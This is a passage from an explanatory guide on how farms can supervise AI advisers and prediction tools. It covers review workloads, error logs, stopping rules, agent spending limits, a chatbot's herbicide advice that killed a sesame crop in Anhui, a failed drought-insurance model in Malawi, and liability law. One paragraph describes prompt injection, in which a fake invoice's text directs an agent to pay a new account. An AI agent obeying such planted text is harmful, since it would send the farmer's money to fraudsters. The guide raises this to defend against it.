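Workload could make careful review harder. The 30 officers surveyed supported an average of 1,481 farmers each. If a tenth of those farmers sent a report in the same week and each report took five minutes to review, an officer would need about 12 hours. The system saves time by reusing approved advice, which it did in 60% of the simulated cases, but it is unclear from the paper whether an officer rechecks that advice before it is reused. If not, carelessly approved advice could go to many farms.

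Farmers said they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had verified it. This trust is helpful if officers catch errors, but if they only approve drafts, labelling the advice "verified" encourages farmers to rely on it too much.

A supplier could test how well reviewers catch mistakes by including drafts with deliberate errors in a training exercise, such as a banned product, ten times the correct dose or the wrong growth stage. It should count how many of these the reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they change unnecessarily. A farm could run a small version on paper with its own agronomist. In daily work, the agronomist could read the dose from the label before seeing the tool's figure, so that the draft doesn't influence the reading.

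Asking the language model to review its own advice is not a substitute for supervising it. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model revised its advice to a Japanese rice farm ten times. Twelve crop scientists rated the third and fourth revisions best, about a third better than the original, and the last ones worse than the original. The later versions included more about costs, without cost data to support it. Other language models ranked the versions in a similar order to the scientists but scored them all too high.

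### A log and a stopping rule

A log lets the farmer judge the tool by its whole record instead of its most memorable success or failure. This entry for the example farm would take a minute or two to write:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and field | 14 April, Mill Field |
| Farmer's own estimate, written first | 50 kg/ha of nitrogen |
| Tool's recommendation | 60 kg/ha |
| Main inputs | Satellite image from 9 April, nitrogen at £1/kg, wheat at £200/t |
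| Model version | 4.2 |
| Action and reason | Applied 60 kg/ha because the crop looked pale |
| Outcome | Added after harvest |

Rejected advice belongs in the log too. Otherwise the farmer can't tell whether overriding the tool usually helps.

The routine has to be easy enough to keep up. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) reports that managers on two farms opened a sensor dashboard only sporadically and said interpreting its graphs required agronomic expertise. A short weekly message listing unusual readings may therefore be more useful than charts.

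#### Comparing the tool with the field

A soil probe that gives exactly the same reading for a week, or doesn't respond to 20 mm of rain, has probably failed. Gradual drift is harder to spot, so it is worth comparing each probe with its neighbours and occasionally with a soil sample.

Disagreement between tools is another warning, as it was with Wang and Yang's nitrogen models. But two tools that use the same satellite image can give the same wrong result, so the crop still needs checking on foot even when they agree.

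At harvest, the farmer can check the combine's yield monitor against weighbridge tickets. If the monitor shows an average of 8.6 t/ha and the tickets show 8.0 t/ha at the same moisture, the farmer should multiply the monitor's figures by 8.0 ÷ 8.6 = 0.93 before storing them. Otherwise the next forecast may start from a yield that is too high.

#### Deciding when to stop

It is best to decide in advance how much error will send the farm back to its baseline. For a tool that makes frequent forecasts, a method from factory quality control works well. Each week the farmer adds the latest error to a running total and subtracts an allowance:

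new total = old total + this week's error − allowance

A farmer can monitor a tool during the season by keeping a running total of its errors. After checking each forecast, the farmer adds the size of the error to the total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. Suppose a tool forecasts soil moisture a week ahead and is usually wrong by about 2 percentage points. The farmer sets an allowance of 3 points and decides to stop using the tool if the total passes 5.

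| Week | Error, percentage points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6: stop |

Three moderately large errors in a row triggered the rule, although none would have looked alarming alone. The largest error, in week 2, didn't trigger it. The rule therefore guards against both overreacting to one mistake and ignoring a gradual decline. Applying it to the tool's past forecasts will show whether the limits would have caused too many false alarms.

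Some mistakes justify stopping use of the tool at once, such as recommending a herbicide that the label doesn't allow on the crop. The farm would then use its five-year average yield, the standard nitrogen advice or its agronomist's spray plan. The farmer should also decide what would justify using the tool again, such as an explanation from the supplier followed by four weeks of acceptable forecasts.

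### Updating the budget in June

Suppose the tool still forecasts 8.5 t/ha for the example farm in late June, but the crop looks thin. The farmer counts ears in several parts of each field and finds an average of 420 per square metre, with 40 grains in each. At the farm's usual grain weight of 0.045 g, the yield would be:

420 × 40 × 0.045 g = 756 g/m², or about 7.6 t/ha

Both figures are uncertain. Suppose the tool's forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.0 t/ha and the farmer's June estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 t/ha. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.7²) = 1.2 t/ha, so the gap of 0.9 t/ha is unremarkable. A gap of more than 2.4 t/ha, twice the standard deviation, would suggest a fault in the tool or the count.

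A sensible way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared standard deviation. The weights are 1 for the tool and about 2 for the count:

(8.5 + 2 × 7.6) ÷ 3 = 7.9 t/ha

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.58 t/ha if the two errors are unrelated. A very dry July could make both estimates too high, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

At 7.9 t/ha, the farm's expected £10,000 surplus becomes a £14,000 shortfall, and the chance that this crop won't cover the loan repayments rises from 40% to about 73%. The table shows when the shortfall would appear in the bank account. It assumes that the account for this crop started at zero, wheat stays at £200 a tonne, and the farmer sells 500 tonnes in August, 600 in September and the rest in November.

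| Month | Costs and loan repayments | Balance in original budget | Balance at 7.9 t/ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | £255,000 so far | −£255,000 | −£255,000 |
| July | £10,000 | −£265,000 | −£265,000 |
| August | £20,000 | −£185,000 | −£185,000 |
| September | £45,000 | −£110,000 | −£110,000 |
| November | None | £10,000 | −£14,000 |

The two balances are identical until November, because the missing grain is the last to be sold. A farmer who watched only the bank account might order next year's fertiliser in September without noticing the problem.

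By late June the farmer can save little on this crop, but can still postpone the £8,000 machine, hold off further forward sales and speak to the bank. An overdraft of about £44,000 would cover nine outcomes in ten if the price holds. The farmer should log the tool's forecast, the ear count and the combined estimate separately, to see at harvest which was closest.

### Outages and silent updates

On 10 May 2024, a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning while many American farmers were planting maize. Their tractors use correction signals from ground stations to steer within a few centimetres. LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, warned customers that the storm had distorted these corrections and that machines were steering off their lines. Farmers could stop and wait for the signal to recover, or steer by hand if they could still see where they had planted.

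The dealer also warned that rows planted during the storm might not match the guidance lines saved in the machine, which could cause trouble months later when farmers returned to spray or harvest. After an outage, a farmer should mark the affected fields in the log and check the saved lines before using them again.

On the example farm, the driver could follow the tramlines, the wheel tracks left unsown for the sprayer and spreader. The farm also needs offline copies of its field maps, planned rates and product labels. If the software fails on a good spraying day, the driver can carry on from an approved plan rather than from memory.

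An unannounced update is hard to notice because the tool keeps working. One check is to save the inputs for a few fields from past seasons and run them again each month. If the forecast for this year's crop falls by 0.4 t/ha in a month and the forecasts for the saved fields fall by 0.3 t/ha, most of the drop probably comes from a change in the software or its background data, because the saved inputs are the same.

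A farmer can check a language-model adviser by repeating a few saved questions about labels and units. The wording of its answers will vary, so only changes in the facts or numbers matter. If it starts to answer one of these questions wrongly, the farmer should rely on the label or the agronomist until the supplier explains the change.

### Agents that spend money or control machines

An agent that helps with a form, like the one Case described in the subsidy application, can save time at a deadline, but one that can also order inputs or send instructions to a machine needs limits that it can't change. The bank, the supplier's ordering system or the farm management system has to enforce those limits, because the model may misread a written request not to overspend or lose track of it during a long task.

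An agent that places orders needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each order. With a cap of £500 an order, it could still spend the example farm's whole £10,000 surplus in 20 orders. A separate account holding £1,000 would stop it after two orders of that size. Giving each purchase a unique reference number also helps to catch duplicates, since an agent that receives no confirmation may place the same order again.

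The approval screen should show enough for the farmer to catch a mistake. For the season's nitrogen order, it should give the product, tonnage, price, delivery date and supplier. The farm needs 43,800 kg of nitrogen, which is about 127 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. An order for 43.8 tonnes would suggest that the agent had confused the weight of nitrogen with the weight of the product.

Too many approval requests could make the farmer careless, as the Kentucky dairy alerts suggest. The agent can therefore do easily reversible things alone, such as drafting an email or filling a shopping basket. The farmer's attention is better kept for actions that are expensive or hard to undo:

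| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reading records and drafting a budget | No approval, but the agent works on a copy of the files |
| Ordering routine supplies | Approved suppliers only, up to £1,000 a month, with a right to cancel |
| Ordering fertiliser or pesticide | The farmer approves every order |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | The farmer phones the supplier on a known number |
| Selling grain | The agent prepares the figures but can't sign |
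| Sending a rate map to the spreader | The machine rejects rates outside a set range, and the driver confirms the field and product |
| Starting to spray | A person checks the label and starts the job |

Agents that read emails and web pages may also treat text written by a stranger as an instruction. For example, a fake invoice could contain a request to pay a new account. An agent that reads outside messages should therefore not be able to make payments without approval.

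Before giving an agent any of these permissions, the farmer can let it run for a month in draft mode, where it prepares orders and instructions but can't send them. The farmer can then go through the log to see which drafts they would have approved. The farmer should also practise cutting off the agent's access, and check that doing so stops any orders or machine jobs already waiting to go out.

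## Losses from failed predictions and who bears them

Some errors will get past even careful supervision, and the farmer bears the loss unless a contract, an insurer or a court passes it to someone else. In one well-documented case, a farmer had received nothing when the news reports came out. In another, a government waited eight months longer than planned for an insurance payout.

### A sesame crop in Chuzhou

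On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, in eastern China's Anhui province, asked a chatbot how to kill weeds and insects together in sesame. Wu had used it for about a year to decide when to spray and fertilise, and its earlier answers had seemed sound. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that Wu asked about weeds in rice before asking about sesame, and then mentioned spraying by drone. The chatbot produced a plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole crop, and the seedlings began dying the next day.

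Wu lost 150 mu of sesame, or 10 hectares (a mu is a Chinese unit equal to one-fifteenth of a hectare). OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that wrongly gives the area as 150 acres, or about 61 hectares. Anyone adding up losses from that database would overstate this one about sixfold.

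Some English reports also garbled the chemicals' names. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation, and a farmer would not find the names it gives in a pesticide register. The Chinese names appear in 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which reprints a Litchi News report. 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), another Chinese version, is dated 1 August.

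| Name in the Chinese report | Proper English name | Machine translation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | Haloxyfop-P-methyl | "high-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | Kills grass weeds |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | Fomesafen | "flusulfasulfaether" | Kills broad-leaved weeds, mainly in soybeans |
| 噻虫嗪 | Thiamethoxam | "thiamethoxazine" | Kills insects |
| 甲维盐 | Emamectin benzoate | "methyl salt" | Kills insects |

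The advice to use haloxyfop-P-methyl was reasonable, because it kills grasses and spares most broad-leaved crops, including sesame. The other recommended herbicide, fomesafen, kills many broad-leaved plants, so it can kill the sesame along with the weeds. A technician told Litchi News that growers can use fomesafen in some other crops, but only by aiming it at the weeds. A drone can't aim it that way when it sprays the whole field.

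Wu's question may not have had a good chemical answer. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's main sesame-growing areas and found that suitable herbicides were in seriously short supply and broad-leaved weeds were a common problem. A sound reply would have dealt with the grasses and told Wu to ask an agronomist about the other weeds.

#### What the reports establish

The spray recipe is the best-established detail, because a Litchi News reporter read the chat log. Wu also said the seedlings died within a day, which fits fomesafen because it scorches leaves quickly, whereas haloxyfop-P-methyl usually takes a week or more to kill a plant.

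The evidence that fomesafen caused the damage is good but incomplete. The chatbot named fomesafen when Wu asked what had gone wrong, but it was also the source of the original mistake. Local pesticide dealers provided better evidence when they confirmed that fomesafen is unsuitable for sesame. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians inspected the fields, whereas Litchi News quotes a technician only on the herbicide's general effects. Neither report mentions a laboratory test for residues or an unsprayed strip for comparison.

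The size of the loss is the least certain part. Later reports put it at 150,000 yuan, but Litchi News gives no figure. That is exactly 1,000 yuan a mu, so someone may have multiplied the area by a round number. It is unclear whether the figure refers to lost sales or lost profit, or whether Wu could have sown another crop.

The damage could also continue into the next season. 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official guidance for Heilongjiang in China's far north-east, advises against planting maize, rice, oilseed rape or vegetables within a year of a high dose of fomesafen. Fomesafen probably breaks down faster in Anhui, which is much warmer, and the guidance doesn't list wheat.

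百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao, a general-purpose product from ByteDance, but Litchi News doesn't name it. The supplier's customer service told Litchi News that the software had no knowledge base of its own and compiled public information from the internet. Customer service agreed to log Wu's loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by publication.

Small print above the chat warned that AI output might be wrong and needed checking. Wu had never noticed it, and said that a caution in the answer itself would have prevented the loss. A warning that appears above every answer doesn't help users tell which ones are dangerous. 财富中文网's *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (2026) reported in June that Doubao had started adding warnings to answers about investment, medicine, law, psychology and medication. That list, which came from the chatbot's own explanation and may be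 incomplete, did not include pesticides.

### A drought payout in Malawi

In 2015 the government of Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with its own insurance company. It was index insurance, which pays according to a measurement or a model's output rather than assessed losses. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether maize had enough water, then estimated how many people a shortfall would affect and what helping them would cost. Its failure is relevant to any tool with built-in assumptions about a crop, although it was not a machine-learned model.

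Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, writes that Malawi was entitled to part of any estimated cost above $58.58 million, up to a maximum payout of $30 million. The threshold corresponded to 1.39 million people.

Drought then ruined much of the 2016 harvest. In May, the government, UN agencies and charities assessed that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594 people, so it triggered no payout. It also placed all of them in the central region, but field surveys found the worst damage in the south.

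Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi* gives ARC's explanation that the main error was the assumed type of maize. The model was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day type. The dry spells came when the faster maize most needed water, and it matured too soon for later rain to make up for the lack of water. Correcting the assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people.

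ARC found that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges, so checking the weather data would not have exposed the problem. In an interim analysis, ARC suggested that the mistake might have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming. A model can therefore reproduce past harvests well and still depend on practices farmers have abandoned.

ARC concluded that the model was sound but the crop information was out of date. Reeves disagrees, pointing out that the model ignored rising food prices, the effects of earlier bad harvests and how far the crop had grown when a dry spell struck. Both explanations may be partly right. The wrong maize type explains why there was no payout at first, but even the corrected estimate was less than a third of the official figure of 6.5 million people.

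Malawi received an insurance payout of $8.1 million in January 2017. The government had planned for any payout to arrive in May 2016, so that food distribution could begin by August, and it had to look for money elsewhere while it waited. The payout was larger than the premium but covered only about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of responding to the drought.

The policy had no agreed procedure for disputing the result. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's staff refused a review and that the government had to appeal to ARC's board. ARC denied any negotiation and described the change as an agreement to correct the crop type. Malawi did not renew its policy the following season, but it later bought another. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reports that the later policy paid out in August 2024 for that year's drought.

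Basis risk is the difference between what an index policy pays and what the buyer loses. A farmer considering such a policy can ask which variety, sowing date and soil the model assumes, and how to challenge its result. Checking those assumptions each year is worthwhile, because a change of variety may make the policy less reliable.

### One poor harvest on the example farm

Suppose the example farm budgets on a forecast of 8.5 t/ha and harvests 7. At £200 a tonne, its income is £60,000 below budget. The budgeted profit of £40,000 becomes a loss of £20,000, and after £30,000 of loan repayments the farm is £50,000 short.

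The shortfall first appears in the operating loan. Suppose the farm borrowed £120,000 to pay for its nitrogen and other variable costs. The table leaves out interest.

| | Budget, 8.5 t/ha | Harvest, 7 t/ha |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat sales | £340,000 | £280,000 |
| Overheads and rent | −£180,000 | −£180,000 |
| Other loan repayments | −£30,000 | −£30,000 |
| Available for the operating loan | £130,000 | £70,000 |
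| After the £120,000 falls due | £10,000 left | £50,000 still owed |

If the bank agreed to spread the £50,000 over five years at 8% interest, the farm would owe another £14,000 in the first year, more than the £10,000 it has left in a normal year. The yield it needs to meet all its payments would rise from 8.25 to 8.6 t/ha, so even a harvest that matched the original forecast would fall short.

Forward contracts could make the shortfall larger. If the farm had sold 7 t/ha forward, as in the earlier example, the harvest would just fill the contract. If it had sold 8 t/ha because of the forecast, it would have to buy 200 tonnes. At a market price of £240 a tonne, that would add £8,000 to the shortfall.

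After a loss from a failed prediction, the farmer might save cash by buying less nitrogen for the next crop. The farm's yield curve for nitrogen shows how much this would reduce the harvest.

| Cut in nitrogen | Cash saved in spring | Grain lost at harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg/ha | £4,000 | £5,280 |
| 50 kg/ha | £10,000 | £18,000 |
| 100 kg/ha | £20,000 | £52,000 |

Even the smallest cut, which saves £4,000 in spring, gives up £5,280 at harvest. That is like borrowing at 32% for a few months, so an overdraft would be cheaper if the bank offered one. A farm that couldn't borrow might have to make a larger cut, and one bad harvest would then lead to another even in good weather.

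A wrong forecast costs money only through the decisions it changes, so it would not be the cause of the lost £60,000 of income. If the forecast led the farmer to make the larger forward sale and take on the £8,000-a-year machine considered earlier, the loss attributable to it that year would be about £16,000. Sesame was different because following the advice killed the crop. A claim over a bad forecast will usually be smaller and harder to prove than a claim over a bad spray recommendation.

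### When many farms follow one model

Drought already affects neighbouring farms at the same time. Shared software adds another connection, because one fault can affect every user in the same season. Suppose each farm's forecast error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors on any two farms have a correlation of ρ. The average error across n farms then has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

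If the prediction errors on 1,000 farms each have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.0 t/ha and are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.03 t/ha, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the Punjab wheat records, the season's shared effect implies a ρ of about 0.42, which raises the standard deviation of the average error to 0.65 t/ha. Adding more farms barely reduces it. A bank with 1,000 borrowers who budget from the same tool therefore can't count on good results at some farms to offset bad ones at others.

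Correlated errors also make advice more expensive to insure. If 100 farms each have a 5% chance a year of losing £10,000 because of a wrong recommendation, their combined losses average £50,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the total exceeds £110,000 in fewer than one year in 100. If the same error reaches every farm at once, the farms lose nothing in 19 years out of 20 and £1 million in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer needs about nine times as much money available.

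Insurers pass some of this risk to reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. ARC transferred more than half of its $192 million of drought risk for 2015–16 this way. A small software supplier that promised to compensate its customers would need similar backing.

A chatbot with many users could also give many of them the same wrong advice. 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) puts Doubao's monthly users at 382 million in June 2026. Other sesame growers might have received the same recipe, although a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question. A fixed nitrogen formula with a wrong price in it would give everyone who used it a wrong result.

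If many farms sell too much grain forward because the same model overestimates their yields, they will all need to buy replacement grain at the same time, which could raise its price. Imports limit this effect for British wheat, but it could matter more for a specialist crop with few buyers and sellers. A lender can find out how exposed it is to errors in a single model by asking borrowers which tool produced their yield figures.

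### Who pays under current rules

#### Suppliers' terms

Doubao's terms make users responsible for the consequences of acting on its output, according to 财通社. Two users have sued its operator. One cancelled a flight after the chatbot gave the cancellation fee as 5%, but the fee was 40% and the user lost 600 yuan. The other blames the chatbot for recommending an unlucky burial date, and argues that the standard terms put too much responsibility on users and that a general warning isn't enough. The operator denies any fault in the burial case. Neither case had a reported outcome by 20 September 2026. Although neither involves crops, a farmer in Wu's position could make similar arguments about the terms and the warning.

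顾 (2026), in *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责*, describes an earlier Chinese case in which a user sued a different or unnamed AI company over wrong information about university admissions. Chinese law can make a producer pay for a defective product without proof of fault, but in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court classified generative AI as a service. The user lost because the company had given notice of the software's limits and the user had not proved any actual loss.

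A farmer whose crop died could show a loss, but the small-print warning would probably help the supplier. *AI给错答案能起诉大模型平台吗？* (易 and 杨, 2026) quotes a Shanghai lawyer who considers it very difficult to sue a chatbot company over a wrong answer. A chatbot's promise is no substitute for a guarantee. In the university case, the chatbot had offered 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong, but the user received nothing.

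English law limits the liability a supplier can exclude in its standard terms. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires a term excluding liability to a business for negligence to be reasonable. In 1983 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied a similar test in *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds*. Farmers had paid about £200 for cabbage seed that produced a worthless crop, and they lost more than £61,000. The merchant's terms limited its liability to the price of the seed, but the court would not let it rely on that limit. One reason was that seed merchants could insure against such claims without raising their prices much.

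That case is encouraging for farmers but doesn't settle the question for software. A software supplier could argue that the farmer could have checked the advice, whereas nobody could tell by looking at the seed that it was the wrong kind. The argument would be stronger for a free chatbot than for a paid tool advertised for choosing pesticides.

#### Pesticide labels

British, EU, American and Chinese rules all require users to follow the pesticide label, even if a chatbot recommends otherwise. If a farmer sprays a product on a crop that the label doesn't allow, a supplier can argue that the farmer broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. An English court could also reduce any compensation to reflect the farmer's share of the blame.

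#### Crop insurance

In the United States, federal crop insurance covers natural causes of loss such as drought, but not losses caused by failure to follow good farming practices. The standard policy defines these largely by what agricultural experts recognise as suitable for the area. A farm that used an AI tool could therefore still claim for a crop lost to drought, provided its practices were sound. The insurance would not normally cover a crop killed by the wrong herbicide. A farmer who wants to try something unusual that a chatbot suggests would be safer getting a written opinion from a local agronomist first than relying on the chat log.

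England has no equivalent government-subsidised scheme. The example farm would probably bear the whole loss itself unless it had bought private cover.

#### Human advisers

Under English law, an adviser who accepts responsibility for advice, knowing that a client will rely on it, must take reasonable care. An agronomist who signs a spray plan will therefore find it hard to avoid responsibility by pointing out that software drafted it. The farmer still has to prove that a competent adviser would not have given the advice, because a careful forecast that turns out wrong is not negligent.

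A professional adviser often has insurance that can pay a successful claim, so the farmer has a practical reason to get important recommendations in the adviser's own name and to ask about the insurance before the season starts.

#### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage caused by defective products, without the victim having to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after that date.

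The new rules cover software, but they don't cover a farm business's crop losses. According to the European Parliament's summary, only natural persons can claim compensation, which excludes farming companies. The summary lists the harms covered as death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as a commercial wheat crop, even if the farmer is self-employed. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows the same exclusion in the Commission's original proposal.

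Another reason the rules would not cover a bad yield forecast is that it causes financial loss without damaging property. Under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, which gives chatbot suppliers a further argument against liability. The rules could still help a farmer injured by a defective spraying robot, or a neighbour whose private garden it sprayed.

The directive doesn't apply in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs defective products there, also excludes damage to business property. The example farm would therefore have to base a claim on its contract or on negligence.

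### Who should bear the loss

The case for leaving losses with the farmer is that the farmer makes the final decision and can often check the advice with little effort. Reading a pesticide label takes a few minutes and would probably have saved Wu's crop. The farmer also knows the field and keeps the extra profit when the advice is good. If suppliers had to pay for every bad outcome, some users would stop checking, and general chatbots might refuse to answer farm questions.

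The case for making the farmer bear the loss is weaker when the farmer can't check the output. No farmer can inspect a yield model's training data, and one farm's strip trials are too small to confirm a typical gain from better nitrogen advice. The supplier can test the tool once for all its customers, see errors reported from many farms, and fix a fault for everyone. It has more reason to fix faults if it pays for the damage.

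Compensating farmers for bad advice need not cost a supplier much if errors are independent. Suppose a supplier charges £5 a hectare to 1,000 farms the size of the example farm, earning £1 million a year. If one farm a year lost 20 hectares of wheat because of its advice, full compensation would cost up to £34,000, or 17p per hectare covered. But if one outdated label in its library caused the same loss on 100 farms, compensation could reach £3.4 million. A supplier without insurance could go bankrupt and leave farmers' valid claims unpaid.

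A human adviser is well placed to catch a bad recommendation and is usually easier to hold responsible than a distant software company, but needs enough time to review each case. Making busy reviewers, such as the Ghanaian extension officers described earlier, pay for missed errors would probably discourage them from using the tool without improving their reviews.

The fairest way to divide losses probably depends on the kind of advice. A supplier of pesticide advice can check each recommendation against a register of approved uses, so it is reasonable to make the supplier share the loss if it doesn't. The farmer should still bear part of the loss for ignoring the label. Much of the error in yield forecasts comes from weather that nobody could predict. The farmer should bear the losses from that error, while the supplier should bear those from faults it could have avoided, such as misleading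 accuracy figures or a model change it hid from customers.

### Records to keep for a claim

In advice that 百姓关注 passed on, the Anhui news outlet 安徽视讯 tells farmers to keep their conversations with the AI and a list of the products they used. Wu's chat log let a reporter confirm the recipe the tool had recommended, but a claim usually also has to show what the farmer did, what damage followed and what would have happened otherwise.

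- **The advice.** Save the full conversation or recommendation, including the question, any warnings, the date and the model version. A screenshot of the answer alone may leave out a detail that the farmer gave wrongly.
- **The terms.** Keep a copy of the contract, the supplier's advertising and any guarantee as they stood on that date, since online versions can change.
- **The treatment.** Keep receipts, labels, batch numbers and the spray record, with the dose, field, weather and sprayer settings. These help to rule out a faulty product or a mistake by the operator.
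- **The damage.** Photograph the crop every day and leave an untreated area if there is one. Ask an independent agronomist to inspect the field and take samples before anyone ploughs it up, because residues can disappear.
- **The alternative.** Keep the farmer's own estimate from the log, the standard advice and the yields of similar fields that didn't get the treatment. For a bad forecast, keep the budget and emails showing which purchases or sales depended on it.
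- **The cost.** Keep bank statements, grain contracts, weighbridge tickets and receipts for resowing. Subtract any costs the farm saved, such as harvesting, so that the claim reflects the real loss.

The farmer should notify the supplier, the adviser and any insurer in writing as soon as the damage appears, because some policies and contracts set short deadlines. Notifying them before resowing is safest because it gives them a chance to inspect the crop.
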